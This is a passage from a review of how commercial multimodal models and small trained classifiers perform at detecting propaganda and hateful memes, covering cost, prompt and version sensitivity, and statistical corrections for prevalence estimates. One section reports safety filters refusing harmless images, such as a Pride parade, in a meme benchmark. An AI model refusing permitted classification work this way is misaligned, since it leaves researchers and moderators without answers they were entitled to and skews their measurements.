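The fine-tuned model scored 17 points lower on average when its training memes came from another dataset. It then did no better than GPT-4o or the same model without fine-tuning, which averaged 61.7%.

But GPT-4o's scores in this test are unusually low. Its F1 on Harm-P was 5.6%, so it must have correctly flagged very few of the harmful memes. With the zero-shot prompt of Rizwan and colleagues, it correctly classified 75.9% of the Hateful Memes and 86.4% of the MAMI memes, 12 and 24 points more, respectively, than the model trained on another dataset. The test sets are not identical, but these differences are large.

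*Small Cues, Big Consequences* reports a similar result for smaller classifiers. After training on PrideMM, MemePIVOT classified 76.9% of that dataset's memes correctly, but only 61.1% of those in Hateful Memes. Three other classifiers trained on PrideMM scored between 54.6% and 58.0% on Hateful Memes, little better than guessing.

The last column of the table shows results for a method that recovers much of the loss without retraining. Mei and colleagues first trained the model to give memes with the same label similar vectors. For each new meme, the software retrieves the most similar labelled memes from the new dataset, and each counts for or against "hateful" in proportion to its similarity. Accuracy levels off at about 20 retrieved memes. This method beat the model's own classifier on new data by a wide margin, but it again requires labels from the new dataset. On Hateful Memes and MAMI,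 it still scored lower than GPT-4o with the better zero-shot prompt.

Changing the rules a fine-tuned model must apply can hurt it as much as changing the memes. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, a version of the open model Llama 4 Scout fine-tuned to detect unsafe prompts and AI output. On random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's rules in the prompt. The original Llama 4 Scout had an F1 of 0.44 with Bluesky's rules. The specialised training apparently made the model worse at following a different policy.

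Fine-tuning can also fail to help on familiar data. In *Labels or Input?* (2025), a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model had an F1 of 63.8% on hateful memes before fine-tuning and 62.0% after. A weaker model with two billion parameters improved from 43.6% to 54.5%. A small training set seems to help most when the model performs poorly before fine-tuning.

These tests all concern hate and other harm. For propaganda, the closest evidence is the SemEval-2024 contest, where GPT-4V trailed the best trained systems in English but outscored nearly all of them in languages without training memes. *Analyzing Persuasive Strategies in Meme Texts* (2024) describes a trained entry that machine-translated the memes' text into English to identify persuasion techniques. It clearly beat the baseline in English, Bulgarian and Macedonian but not in Arabic.

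### What each choice costs

A commercial model costs little to start using, but there is a charge for every image. Rizwan and colleagues paid about $4.10 per thousand memes for GPT-4o with eight examples. To judge their 4,000 posts, Majumdar and colleagues paid $26 to $49 for Gemini 3.5 and $17 to $63 for GPT-5.6, depending on how much policy text the prompt contained. Across both models, that is $4 to $16 per thousand posts, some of which had several images.

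Reasoning can increase the cost even when the answer is a single digit. On HarMeme, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 1,380 tokens per meme (tokens are the pieces of text and image that companies charge for), while Claude Opus 4.6 used about 270 and was more accurate.

Most of the cost of building a small model is in labeling the data. Mei and colleagues trained theirs in under four hours on one graphics processor (GPU). *BELLS-O* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.39 an hour for an H100, a powerful GPU, so a run of that length would cost less than $10. Kmainasi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which needed four newer GPUs and would cost more. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a simple logistic regression on ready-made vectors from the open model Gemma 3. Such a classifier costs almost nothing to train, and this one reached a macro-F1 of 0.771 on Arabic hateful memes.

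Three people judged each of the roughly 5,900 memes in ArMeme, making nearly 18,000 judgements. If each judgement takes a minute and an hour of work costs $20, the labelling costs about $6,000. Other projects need similar numbers of labelled memes. In *MemeGuard*, Mohiuddin, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) labelled 3,745 memes to build a detector for Bengali propaganda that reached a macro-F1 of 0.854.

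Running the small model is cheap if the GPU stays busy. The SafeVision classifier takes 0.3 seconds per image. At that speed, a rented H100 would process 12,000 images an hour for about $0.20 per thousand. The table combines these figures.

| Number of images | Commercial model | Small model, including $6,000 for labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $40–160 | $6,002 |
| 100,000 | $400–1,600 | $6,020 |
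| 1 million | $4,000–16,000 | $6,200 |
| 10 million | $40,000–160,000 | $8,000 |

Under these assumptions, the small model becomes cheaper after between 400,000 and 1.6 million images. A researcher with 20,000 memes would save money by using a commercial model, while a platform that checks a million images a day would recover the cost of the labels within two days. If suitable labels already exist, the small model is cheaper almost from the start.

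Hosting and labelling costs can move the break-even point. A GPU that runs all month costs about $1,700 even if few images arrive. According to *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), running the open model Llama-3.2-11B on rented hardware cost about as much per million input tokens as the smaller GPT and Gemini models. A commercial model also needs some labelled memes to measure how often it is wrong. Labelling a test set of 1,000 memes with three judgements each would cost $1,000 at the same rates.

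The small model's upkeep costs depend on how quickly the memes and the definition of propaganda change. If a new election or war makes the training set out of date every six months, the $6,000 cost recurs, and the model has to process at least 400,000 images in those six months to pay for itself. Adding recent labelled memes for the neighbour vote would cost less than building a new training set. A change in the definition of propaganda could also make the old labels wrong, while a commercial model would need only a new prompt and a relabelled test set.

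## How much do the answers change with the prompt, the safety filter and the model version?

A commercial model sometimes gives a different answer about an image when it receives the same request again. A different prompt or a newer version of the model can change many more answers, and a safety filter can block an answer entirely. Accuracy on a single run doesn't measure these effects. A model that labels 85% of memes correctly on every run may be right about the same memes each time or about a partly different set.

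Researchers measure variation between runs by repeating an identical request and counting the images whose label changes. They test the effect of a prompt by changing only the instruction and keeping the same images and model version. They test the effect of a version by sending the same prompt to the old and new models, which is possible only while the company still offers both. Differences between prompts or versions always include some variation between runs, so they are hard to interpret until someone has measured that variation separately.

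### The same request again

A commercial model's results can vary between runs even with the temperature set to zero. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) ran GPT-4o 31 times at temperature zero on the same 625 photographs, and its accuracy varied slightly. Three open models gave the same results every time.

A model's overall score can stay stable even when many of its answers change. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) gave nine models 452 photographs with an essential part of an object edited out, and asked each model twice whether the part was visible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered "not visible" for 42.7% of the images in the first run and 43.8% in the second, a net change of five images. But its answer changed to "not visible" on 27 images and away from it on 22, for a total of 49 images, or 11%. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 25 images, or 6%, and the least consistent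 of the nine models did so on 23%.

Labels change more often when many cases are borderline. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its label between repeated runs for 7 to 16 of 43 video clips (16% to 37%), depending on the set-up. Accuracy differed by seven percentage points (three clips) between the best and worst of five identical runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

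The measured rate of disagreement between runs also depends on the number of runs. If a model labels a meme "propaganda" with probability *p* each time, the chance that *k* runs do not all agree is 1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.9, the chance is 18% with two runs, 27% with three and 65% with ten.

In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT classified 200 road scenes ten times. Its answers varied on 18 scenes for traffic density and 36 for visibility, while two human raters disagreed on 37 and 87. ChatGPT was more consistent than the raters even though it classified each scene ten times and they each did so once. Variation in its answers did not indicate which scenes the raters disagreed about. The two sets shared 4 scenes for traffic density and 15 for visibility, close to the roughly 3 and 16 expected by chance, though the paper suggests the overlap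 means some scenes were hard for both.

Repeating the request and taking the majority answer removes only the random part of the error. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models to follow a path through a picture and list eight colours in order. When two runs of GPT-5.4 were both wrong about a picture, they gave the same wrong list 46.5% of the time, even though very many lists were possible. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 59.7%.

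Nobody appears to have published repeat runs of a commercial model on propaganda memes. The nearest evidence comes from a small Qwen model that Kmainasi and colleagues trained. They used it to label a pool of 15,652 Arabic memes at five temperatures, then picked 2,000 with conflicting labels as uncertain cases for further training, so the labels conflicted on at least about 13% of the pool.

Even modest variation would affect the close results. If GPT-4o changed its verdict on 8% of the 607 ArAIEval memes, about 49 labels would change. If each change were equally likely to correct an answer or introduce an error, the number of correct answers would typically shift by √49, or seven memes, which is 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. A drop of that size would more than erase GPT-4o's lead over the best contest entry.

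### Step-by-step prompting and other changes of wording

In a June 2026 study, Kmainasi and colleagues tested nine models that had not been trained for the task, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. When they left the instruction out (the direct prompt), they also turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. The table gives macro-F1 for four of the nine models.

| Model | Hateful Memes, direct | Hateful Memes, step by step | ArMeme, direct | ArMeme, step by step |
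|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.700 | 0.719 | 0.350 | 0.290 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.340 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.652 | 0.655 | 0.155 | 0.345 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.547 | 0.592 | 0.061 | 0.216 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.627 | 0.649 | 0.218 | 0.298 |

On average, reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.022 on Hateful Memes and 0.079 on ArMeme. The ArMeme average is weak evidence about commercial models, because the whole gain comes from six open models that had labelled less than a third of the memes correctly with the direct prompt. The most extreme case was Llama 3.2, which had labelled about 95% of the test items "not-meme". Reasoning raised its accuracy from 7% to 35%, still below random guessing.

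Kmainasi and colleagues call GPT-4.1 the only model that did worse with reasoning on ArMeme, but Llama 4 Scout's score fell by almost as much. These two models had the highest macro-F1 with the direct prompt. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 fell by 0.060, but its accuracy fell by only one point, or about 11 memes. Labels with few memes could explain the difference, because macro-F1 weights every label equally. If a model labels ten memes "not-meme" and is right about eight, its F1 for that label is 0.24, which adds 0.06 to the macro-F1. Losing those eight correct answers would produce the whole drop. Each prompt was run only once, so the drop could also be due to chance.

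On Hateful Memes, GPT-4.1 flagged fewer memes with the reasoning prompt than with the direct prompt. Its published averages imply that it found about 510 of the 750 hateful memes with the direct prompt and 460 with reasoning, while its false alarms fell from about 330 to 230. Most of the other models instead improved by missing fewer hateful memes. Step-by-step prompting had similarly mixed effects on judgements of persuasiveness.

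The language of the prompt can matter more than reasoning. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested hateful-meme detection in six languages, with instructions in English and in the language of the meme. On Arabic memes, switching the instructions from English to Arabic cut GPT-4o mini's F1 from 0.655 to 0.316, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed, from 0.756 to 0.765. Wang and colleagues report that, with local-language prompts, GPT-4o mini reacted to individual sensitive words and flagged harmless or sarcastic memes that contained them.

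GPT-4o's results also vary between papers. In the tests described earlier, its zero-shot accuracy on the misogynistic memes of MAMI ranged from 62.9% to 86.4%. The prompts differed, but so may have the version of GPT-4o and how unusable answers were handled, so the 24-point range can't be attributed to wording alone.

All these prompts differed in more than their wording. A paraphrase test changes only the words and keeps the criteria the same. *ExPO-HM* (2025) ran one on GPT-4o mini, which it used to grade other models' explanations of hateful memes from 0 to 10. Rewording the grading prompt moved the ten average grades by at most 0.2. That is reassuring, but GPT-4o mini had a human explanation to compare each answer with, and averages can hide changes on single memes. A stricter test would give a commercial model ten paraphrases of one propaganda question and count the labels that changed.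 Running it on the ArAIEval memes would cost between $25 and $100 at the prices that Rizwan, Majumdar and their colleagues paid.

### Answers without a verdict

A model may reply at length without choosing a label, and the researcher's rule for scoring such replies can decide the result. In *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025) asked three open models whether photographs were private. One prompt was a short yes-or-no question. The other repeated the instructions given to human annotators, including to take the role of someone about to upload the pictures. The researchers scored undecided replies first as "private" and then as "public". In the main test set, 25% of the 1,796 images are private.

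| Model and prompt | Undecided | Private images found (undecided = private / public) | Accuracy (undecided = private / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM, short question | 88.0% | 82.4% / 5.1% | 26.5% / 75.7% |
| MiniCPM, annotators' instructions | 21.4% | 67.3% / 34.0% | 67.9% / 72.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, short question | 7.1% | 42.9% / 25.8% | 78.7% / 77.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, annotators' instructions | 1.6% | 21.8% / 16.0% | 77.1% / 75.7% |
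| LLaVA, short question | 0% | 89.3% | 65.4% |
| LLaVA, annotators' instructions | 0% | 51.6% | 81.5% |

With the short question, MiniCPM's accuracy is 26.5% or 75.7% depending on the rule, and neither figure reflects skill. On a second test set, it gave no clear answer for 92% of the images. LLaVA always gave a clear answer, but the longer prompt made it label far fewer images as private. This raised its accuracy by 16 percentage points because most of the images are public.

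A few undecided replies can matter if they are not spread evenly. Phi-3.5-Vision was undecided on 127 images, and the scores imply that about 77 of these (61%) were private, compared with 25% of the whole set. As a result, the rule for counting undecided replies changes the share of private images found by 17 points, even though it affects only 7% of the images.

These results do not show that GPT-4o or Gemini would vary as much. The three models are small, open and fairly old, and two of them did not always answer in the requested form, which commercial models do well. In the test by Wang and colleagues, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, under 0.5% of the answers lacked a valid label. The arithmetic and the need to publish the rule still apply to commercial models, but most of their missing verdicts come from refusals.

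### Refusals and safety filters

An image can go unscored because the model replies that it cannot help, or because a separate filter blocks the request and returns an error or an empty reply. Google lets developers adjust some of its filters. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (2024), which tested text, kept Gemini Pro's filters at their default level and left blocked answers out of the scores.

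Measured refusal rates are mostly low, but refusals are concentrated on sexual or gory material. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini's safety layer refused about 1.1% of inputs. Among inputs whose search term revealed the type of content, it refused 4.8% of those for nudity, 2.6% of those for sexually suggestive material and almost none of those for gambling or dangerous challenges. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 blocked only sexually explicit pictures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked pictures of mutilation, corpses and dead animals.

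A 1.1% refusal rate can distort an estimate of how common harmful images are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are harmful and the filter blocks 11 images, all of them harmful. A researcher who drops the blocked images is left with 39 harmful ones among 989. Even if the model judges all 989 correctly, the estimate falls from 5.0% to 3.9%.

*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) reports a far higher refusal rate, with GPT-4o mini refusing 144 of 487 images (30%) from the Hateful Memes dataset. The refused images include a portrait of Hitler, but also a Pride parade and a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing.

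They then sent the 144 images again without the caption. GPT-4o mini refused 72 and described the other 72, so they attribute half of the refusals to the image and half to the text. The evidence about the text is weaker, because they never sent the text alone. The combination of picture and caption, the more neutral prompt, or variation between runs might explain some of the difference.

Selvanayagam and Kurti counted every refusal as "hateful". Their error table is labelled as excluding refusals, but its entries add up to 487, not the 343 that would remain without the 144 refusals. The table shows 217 memes flagged as hateful, 104 of them wrongly, and they conclude that the model flags aggressively. If the 217 include the 144 refusals, GPT-4o mini itself called only 73 memes hateful.

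Between 40 and 113 of the refused memes were hateful, but the exact number can't be worked out from the published counts. The next table is calculated as if half of the refused memes, or 72, were hateful.

| Treatment of the 144 refusals | Accuracy | Hateful memes found |
|---|---|---|
| Count as "hateful" | 76% | 90% |
| Count as "not hateful" | 76% | 33% |
| Count as errors | 61% | 33% |
| Leave out | 87% | 77% |

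How refusals should be scored depends on what the score is for. A platform that sends every refusal to a human moderator could reasonably count refusals as flags. If refusals are left out, the score covers only the images that the model judged, which favours a model that refuses the hard ones. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test on mental health texts, addresses this by reporting Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores twice, once with its 14 blocked items (out of 600) counted as errors and once without them. *Visual Affect Analysis* instead rescored all its models on only the images that the filters had let through, which makes the comparison between models fair but removes the most extreme pictures.

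Wang and colleagues report under 0.5% invalid answers for a group of models that includes GPT-4o mini, partly on the same collection of memes, which is hard to reconcile with that model's 30%. A refusal depends on the prompt, the settings and the date as well as the image. Most propaganda memes contain neither nudity nor gore, so filters probably affect them less than other harmful images. ArMeme may be a partial exception because its annotators labelled explicit nudity "other", and a model cannot give that label if a filter blocks the image.

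### What happened to the models tested in 2024

For ArMeme, Alam and colleagues used a preview of GPT-4 with vision, GPT-4o with no version date, a preview of Gemini 1.5 Flash from May 2024 and Gemini Pro 1.0. Their paper appeared in June 2024, when the only dated version of GPT-4o was from 13 May. The dates below come from two editions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* list, Google Cloud and an email that Google (2024) sent to developers.

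| Model | End of access |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 6 December 2024 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 23 October 2026 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 12 July 2024 (Gemini API), 21 April 2025 (Google Cloud) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, first stable version | 24 May 2025 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, second stable version | 24 September 2025 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o (later versions), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |

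OpenAI announced the end of the GPT-4 Vision preview in the same month that the ArMeme paper appeared, and closed the model to new users eleven days later. The company may give two weeks' notice for preview models. It promises at least six months for generally available models, but it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o only three months ahead.

After these dates, nobody can repeat the experiments with ordinary access to the models. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but few university groups could afford it. Other researchers can still correct a scoring mistake if the original team published the model's answer to each meme, but not if it published only the averages. Several odd figures in the ArMeme results, such as Gemini's impossible macro-F1 on the two-label test, would be easy to resolve with the original answers. Researchers can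 rerun the small trained models as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company regularly updates the model behind the name "chat-latest", most recently on 24 November 2026. Google has names that switch automatically to the newest stable version. When Google withdrew Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision from its developer site, prompts that users had saved there moved to Gemini 1.5 Flash, while requests from programs failed. A failed request is safer for research than an automatic switch because it can't go unnoticed.

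The only direct comparison of model versions on propaganda suggests that an update can change the answers a great deal. GPT-4o found about 60 more of the 171 propagandistic ArAIEval memes than GPT-4V did, so at least a third of those verdicts must have changed, almost certainly in a consistent direction. A research team that switched versions halfway through a year of memes could mistake the effect of the switch for a sudden rise in propaganda. To detect that effect, the team would need to label a few hundred memes with both versions before the old one is withdrawn.

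### Test images in the training data

Newer models may also have been trained on the test data. Anyone can download ArMeme's images, labels and written explanations from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and the Hateful Memes labels are public too. A model that learned the answers in training is not zero-shot, even if its prompt contains no examples. Training on the images without the labels would probably help a model much less, and is hard to avoid with memes that circulate on social media.

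The published scores show no sign of large-scale memorisation. GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, well after ArMeme, but its results are close to those of the 2024 GPT models. It also got about a quarter of the Hateful Memes wrong. Outsiders cannot rule out that the models saw some of the memes in training, because the companies do not publish their training data.

New memes labelled after a model's training ended would provide a cleaner test. A lower score on them could mean that the model was trained on the old ones, or that the new ones are harder. To separate these explanations, researchers could test both sets on a model from before the old labels became public. OpenAI and Google have already withdrawn the commercial models of that age that were tested on ArMeme, so researchers would have to use an open model from early 2024 instead.

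## What do these error rates mean for moderation and research?

If a platform used GPT-4o to look for propaganda in everything its users post, most of the images it flagged would be ordinary ones, even if its error rates were the same as on the ArAIEval benchmark. About three quarters of its flags were right on that benchmark, but the share would be lower on a platform because propaganda is much rarer there than in a test set.

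### From the benchmark to the platform

On the 607 ArAIEval memes, GPT-4o had a recall of about 68% and a false-alarm rate (the share of ordinary memes it wrongly flagged) of about 8%, as calculated earlier. If both rates held for 100,000 images, of which 2% were propaganda, the model would find about 1,360 of the 2,000 propagandistic images. It would also flag about 7,900 of the 98,000 ordinary ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

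| Prevalence | Propaganda found, per 100,000 images | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.2% (ArAIEval) | 19,110 | 5,766 | 77% |
| 10% | 6,784 | 7,225 | 48% |
| 2% | 1,357 | 7,867 | 15% |
| 0.15% | 102 | 8,015 | 1.3% |

Accuracy, by contrast, would rise from 85.2% on the benchmark to 91.5% at 2% prevalence, but a program that never flagged anything would then score 98%.

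The 2% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the platform, the country and the definition of propaganda. Some kinds of harmful content are rarer still. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), violent and graphic content accounted for 0.15% to 0.16% of what people viewed on Facebook in late 2025. Test sets contain a far higher share of the content they test for, because a score based on a handful of examples would be very noisy. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, 823 of the 1,500 videos are risky.

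Adding many ordinary images makes a test closer to real conditions. *Zero-Shot Protest Event Detection with Images and Large Multimodal Models* (2025) mixed 26,142 protest pictures with a million random ones from Twitter, so that protest pictures made up about 2.5% of the total, though the models it names are not GPT or Gemini. A propaganda test built this way would measure false alarms much more precisely than one with 436 ordinary memes.

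### Automatic removal

False alarms matter most when a platform removes flagged images without human review. In the example, the platform would delete nearly six ordinary images for every propagandistic one. For nine out of ten removals to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.15%, roughly a fiftieth of GPT-4o's. The ArAIEval test is too small to confirm such a rate, because a model that achieved it would probably raise at most one false alarm on the 436 ordinary memes.

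Platforms that remove content automatically report far fewer errors. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, according to TechArena (2026). Automated systems took down 87% of them, and TikTok later reinstated 8.4 million videos, or 4.8% of all removals. If a system with an 8% false-alarm rate screened every upload, it would wrongly remove about 16 times as many videos as TikTok removed in total. Reinstatements probably understate the errors, because not everyone appeals. In its report under European law, TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated decisions were accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. These figures cover automated systems in general, so they are not evidence about commercial multimodal models.

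Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram. The comparable figure in the GPT-4o example is 7.9% of all images. Both are shares of all content, not of removals. If a platform removes 0.5% of its content, and wrongly removes 0.1% of its content, a fifth of its removals are mistakes.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The announcement does not name the underlying models. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) cites a later statement that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly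 outside English, and that users have more trouble getting wrongful removals reversed.

Both accounts could be true, since an average can improve while results in some languages get worse. Meta's comparisons leave out the error rates themselves, so they don't show how many of its removals are wrong. None of the published results is about propaganda.

### Sorting images for human review

The same flags are more useful if a person checks each one before the platform acts. In the example, reviewers would look at about 9,200 images instead of 100,000 and find propaganda in one of every seven, compared with one in 50 in a random selection. At a minute per image, the work would take about 154 hours instead of 1,667. False alarms would then take up reviewers' time, but the more serious errors would be the 640 or so propagandistic images that no reviewer sees.

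A platform can also use a model to clear posts already waiting for review. In a 2025 report cited by TechRound, Meta says that large language models remove apparently harmless posts from the queue when the models' confidence is high. Such models have replaced roughly half of human review requests, according to The Decoder's article *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times.

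Misses matter most when a model is used to clear posts from a review queue, and they make up a larger share of the cleared posts when propaganda is more common. If 2% of images are propaganda, only 0.7% of those GPT-4o clears are propaganda. But a review queue contains posts that users or software have already flagged as suspicious. If propaganda were as common there as in the ArAIEval test, 12% of the images GPT-4o cleared would be propaganda. A platform therefore needs to have people regularly check a sample of the cleared posts.

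### Estimating how common propaganda is

A researcher can estimate how much propaganda circulates even if some labels are wrong, because false alarms raise the estimate and misses lower it, so the errors can cancel out. At GPT-4o's error rates, this happens when 20% of the images are propaganda. When the true share is higher, the model flags too few images. On the ArAIEval test, for example, it flagged 24.9% of the memes, while 28.2% were propaganda. It flags too many when the true share is below 20%. In the example with 2% propaganda, GPT-4o flags 9.2% of the images, more than four times the true share.

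If the error rates are known, a researcher can reverse their effect. The flagged images consist of the propaganda the model finds and the ordinary images it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

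prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the example, this is (0.0922 − 0.0803) / (0.6784 − 0.0803) = 0.02, which is the true value.

Such corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to label 2,977 British police logs, then adjusted the totals for the errors that human reviewers found. The adjustment lowered the estimated share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%.

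#### Why the error rates must come from the same images

The formula gives the right answer only if the recall and false-alarm rate apply to the images under study. The ArAIEval memes are Arabic, passed a filter for memes and had labels on which most annotators agreed. A platform's images also include holiday photographs, advertisements and screenshots, many of which may be easier to recognise as ordinary. If the false-alarm rate on the platform were 5%, GPT-4o would flag 6.3% of the images, and the formula, using the benchmark's rate of 8%, would give a prevalence of −3%. If the platform's rate were 10%, the formula would give 5.2%.

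*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's labels of paired review comments and set negative results to zero, which removes the impossible values without fixing what caused them.

The remedy is to draw a random sample of the images under study, have people label it, and calculate both rates from it. If the goal is to estimate what users see, the sample also has to reflect how often people view each image. A model might do worse on widely shared images, for example, which account for more of what users see.

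#### How many labels the correction needs

Even error rates measured on the right population may be too imprecise to give a useful correction. When the rates are estimated from only 171 propagandistic and 436 ordinary images, the 95% interval around the corrected estimate of 2% runs from zero to about 6%. Nearly all this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when recall and the false-alarm rate are close, because it then divides by a number near zero.

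Estimating prevalence can take less hand-labelling without the model. To estimate a prevalence of 2% to within one percentage point, a researcher could label about 750 random images by hand and take the share that are propaganda. With GPT-4o's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction would require about 9,000 hand-labelled images for the same precision.

An alternative called PPI++ starts from the hand-labelled estimate and uses the model only to adjust it:

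prevalence = propaganda share in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share in all images − flagged share in the labelled sample)

If the labelled sample happens to contain too many flagged images, the second term lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. For GPT-4o at 2% prevalence, the best λ is about 0.14, and the method reduces hand labelling by only about 8%. At the benchmark's prevalence, it would reduce it by 39%.

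The model helps more if the researcher also uses it to choose which images to label. In the example, the researcher could take 30% of the hand-labelled sample from the flagged images, which make up 9% of the total, and weight the results to restore the true proportions. About 450 labels would then give the same precision as 750 labels on randomly chosen images.

#### Daily measurement at Pinterest

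The image-sharing site Pinterest uses a similar idea. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has run for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Each day, software samples images and videos, favouring those with many views and high scores from separate risk models. This makes violations 6 to 11 times as common as they would be in a sample based on views alone. A multimodal model labels the sample according to the written policy, but its labels do not lead to any removals. To estimate the share, the software weights each label to correct for the uneven selection.

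The company first used models of GPT-4's generation and has since moved to newer ones. It keeps the absolute error rates confidential but compares several models with a single trained human reviewer, using experts' labels as the correct answers for both. The table shows the differences in percentage points for two unnamed policies.

| Labeller | Recall, policy A | False alarms, policy A | Recall, policy B | False alarms, policy B |
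|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model answers | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Gemini found more violations than the human reviewer under both policies, but it also raised more false alarms. When violations are rare, the extra false alarms can distort a prevalence estimate more than the extra detections improve it. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Missed violations matter less, since a recall of 90% lowers the estimate by only a tenth. The team therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms.

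Pinterest normally doesn't correct its estimates. Its rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen formula once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the GPT-4o example, the false-alarm rate is 87% of the measured prevalence. Dobi and colleagues add that the false alarms are rarely harmless images and usually fall just short of breaking the rules, so an inflated estimate still reflects something users might dislike.

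Changes in human labelling can also shift a measured trend. Meta's estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. The company attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and review procedures. It plans to use AI for these measurements in its next reports.

### Coding images for research

Political scientists and communication researchers sort large collections of images into categories and count the images in each. In *GPT-4o for Visual Political Communication*, Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff (2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,074 Instagram images from the 2021 German election campaign. The prompt included three example images for each of eight image types, so the test was not zero-shot.

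With the best prompt, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.90 for campaign events and 0.89 for collages, the two most common types, but only 0.62 for campaign material and 0.51 for behind-the-scenes pictures. These errors would distort the counts for some types. Judging from its precision and recall, GPT-4o labelled about 51 pictures as behind the scenes when there were 31, and undercounted pictures of politicians meeting voters by about a third. Its count of campaign events was almost exactly right.

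Errors can also distort comparisons between groups when the error rate differs between them. Suppose that 2% of images are propaganda both before and during an election campaign, but that political jokes during the campaign raise the false-alarm rate from 6% to 10%. At GPT-4o's recall, the flagged share rises from 7.2% to 11.2%, and a regression would show a clear campaign effect even though the share of propaganda did not change. Collecting more images would make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

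#### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a method to correct such regressions, called design-based supervised learning. Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, applied it to pictures of protests, images from the Black Lives Matter movement on Twitter and American news coverage of migrant caravans. They show that even the small errors of a highly accurate model can bias the results substantially. The method has four steps:

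1. The researcher selects images at random for experts to label, so that each image has a known probability *π* of selection.
2. A statistical model uses the expert labels to learn how to predict them from the AI labels and other information about the images. Its prediction for an image is *g*.
3. The researcher replaces each image's label with a corrected value, *g* + (*R*/*π*)(*Y* − *g*). *Y* is the expert label (1 for propaganda, 0 for not), and *R* is 1 if an expert labelled the image and 0 otherwise.
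4. The regression uses the corrected values in place of the AI labels.

For an image that no expert labelled, the corrected value is the prediction. Suppose experts label a tenth of the images, and the prediction for one type of meme is 0.5, but only 15% of these memes are propaganda. The corrected value is 0.5 for a meme without an expert label, 5.5 for one that an expert calls propaganda and −4.5 for one that an expert calls ordinary. None of these values makes sense as a label for a single meme, but their average over all memes of this type is 0.15, the true share of propaganda.

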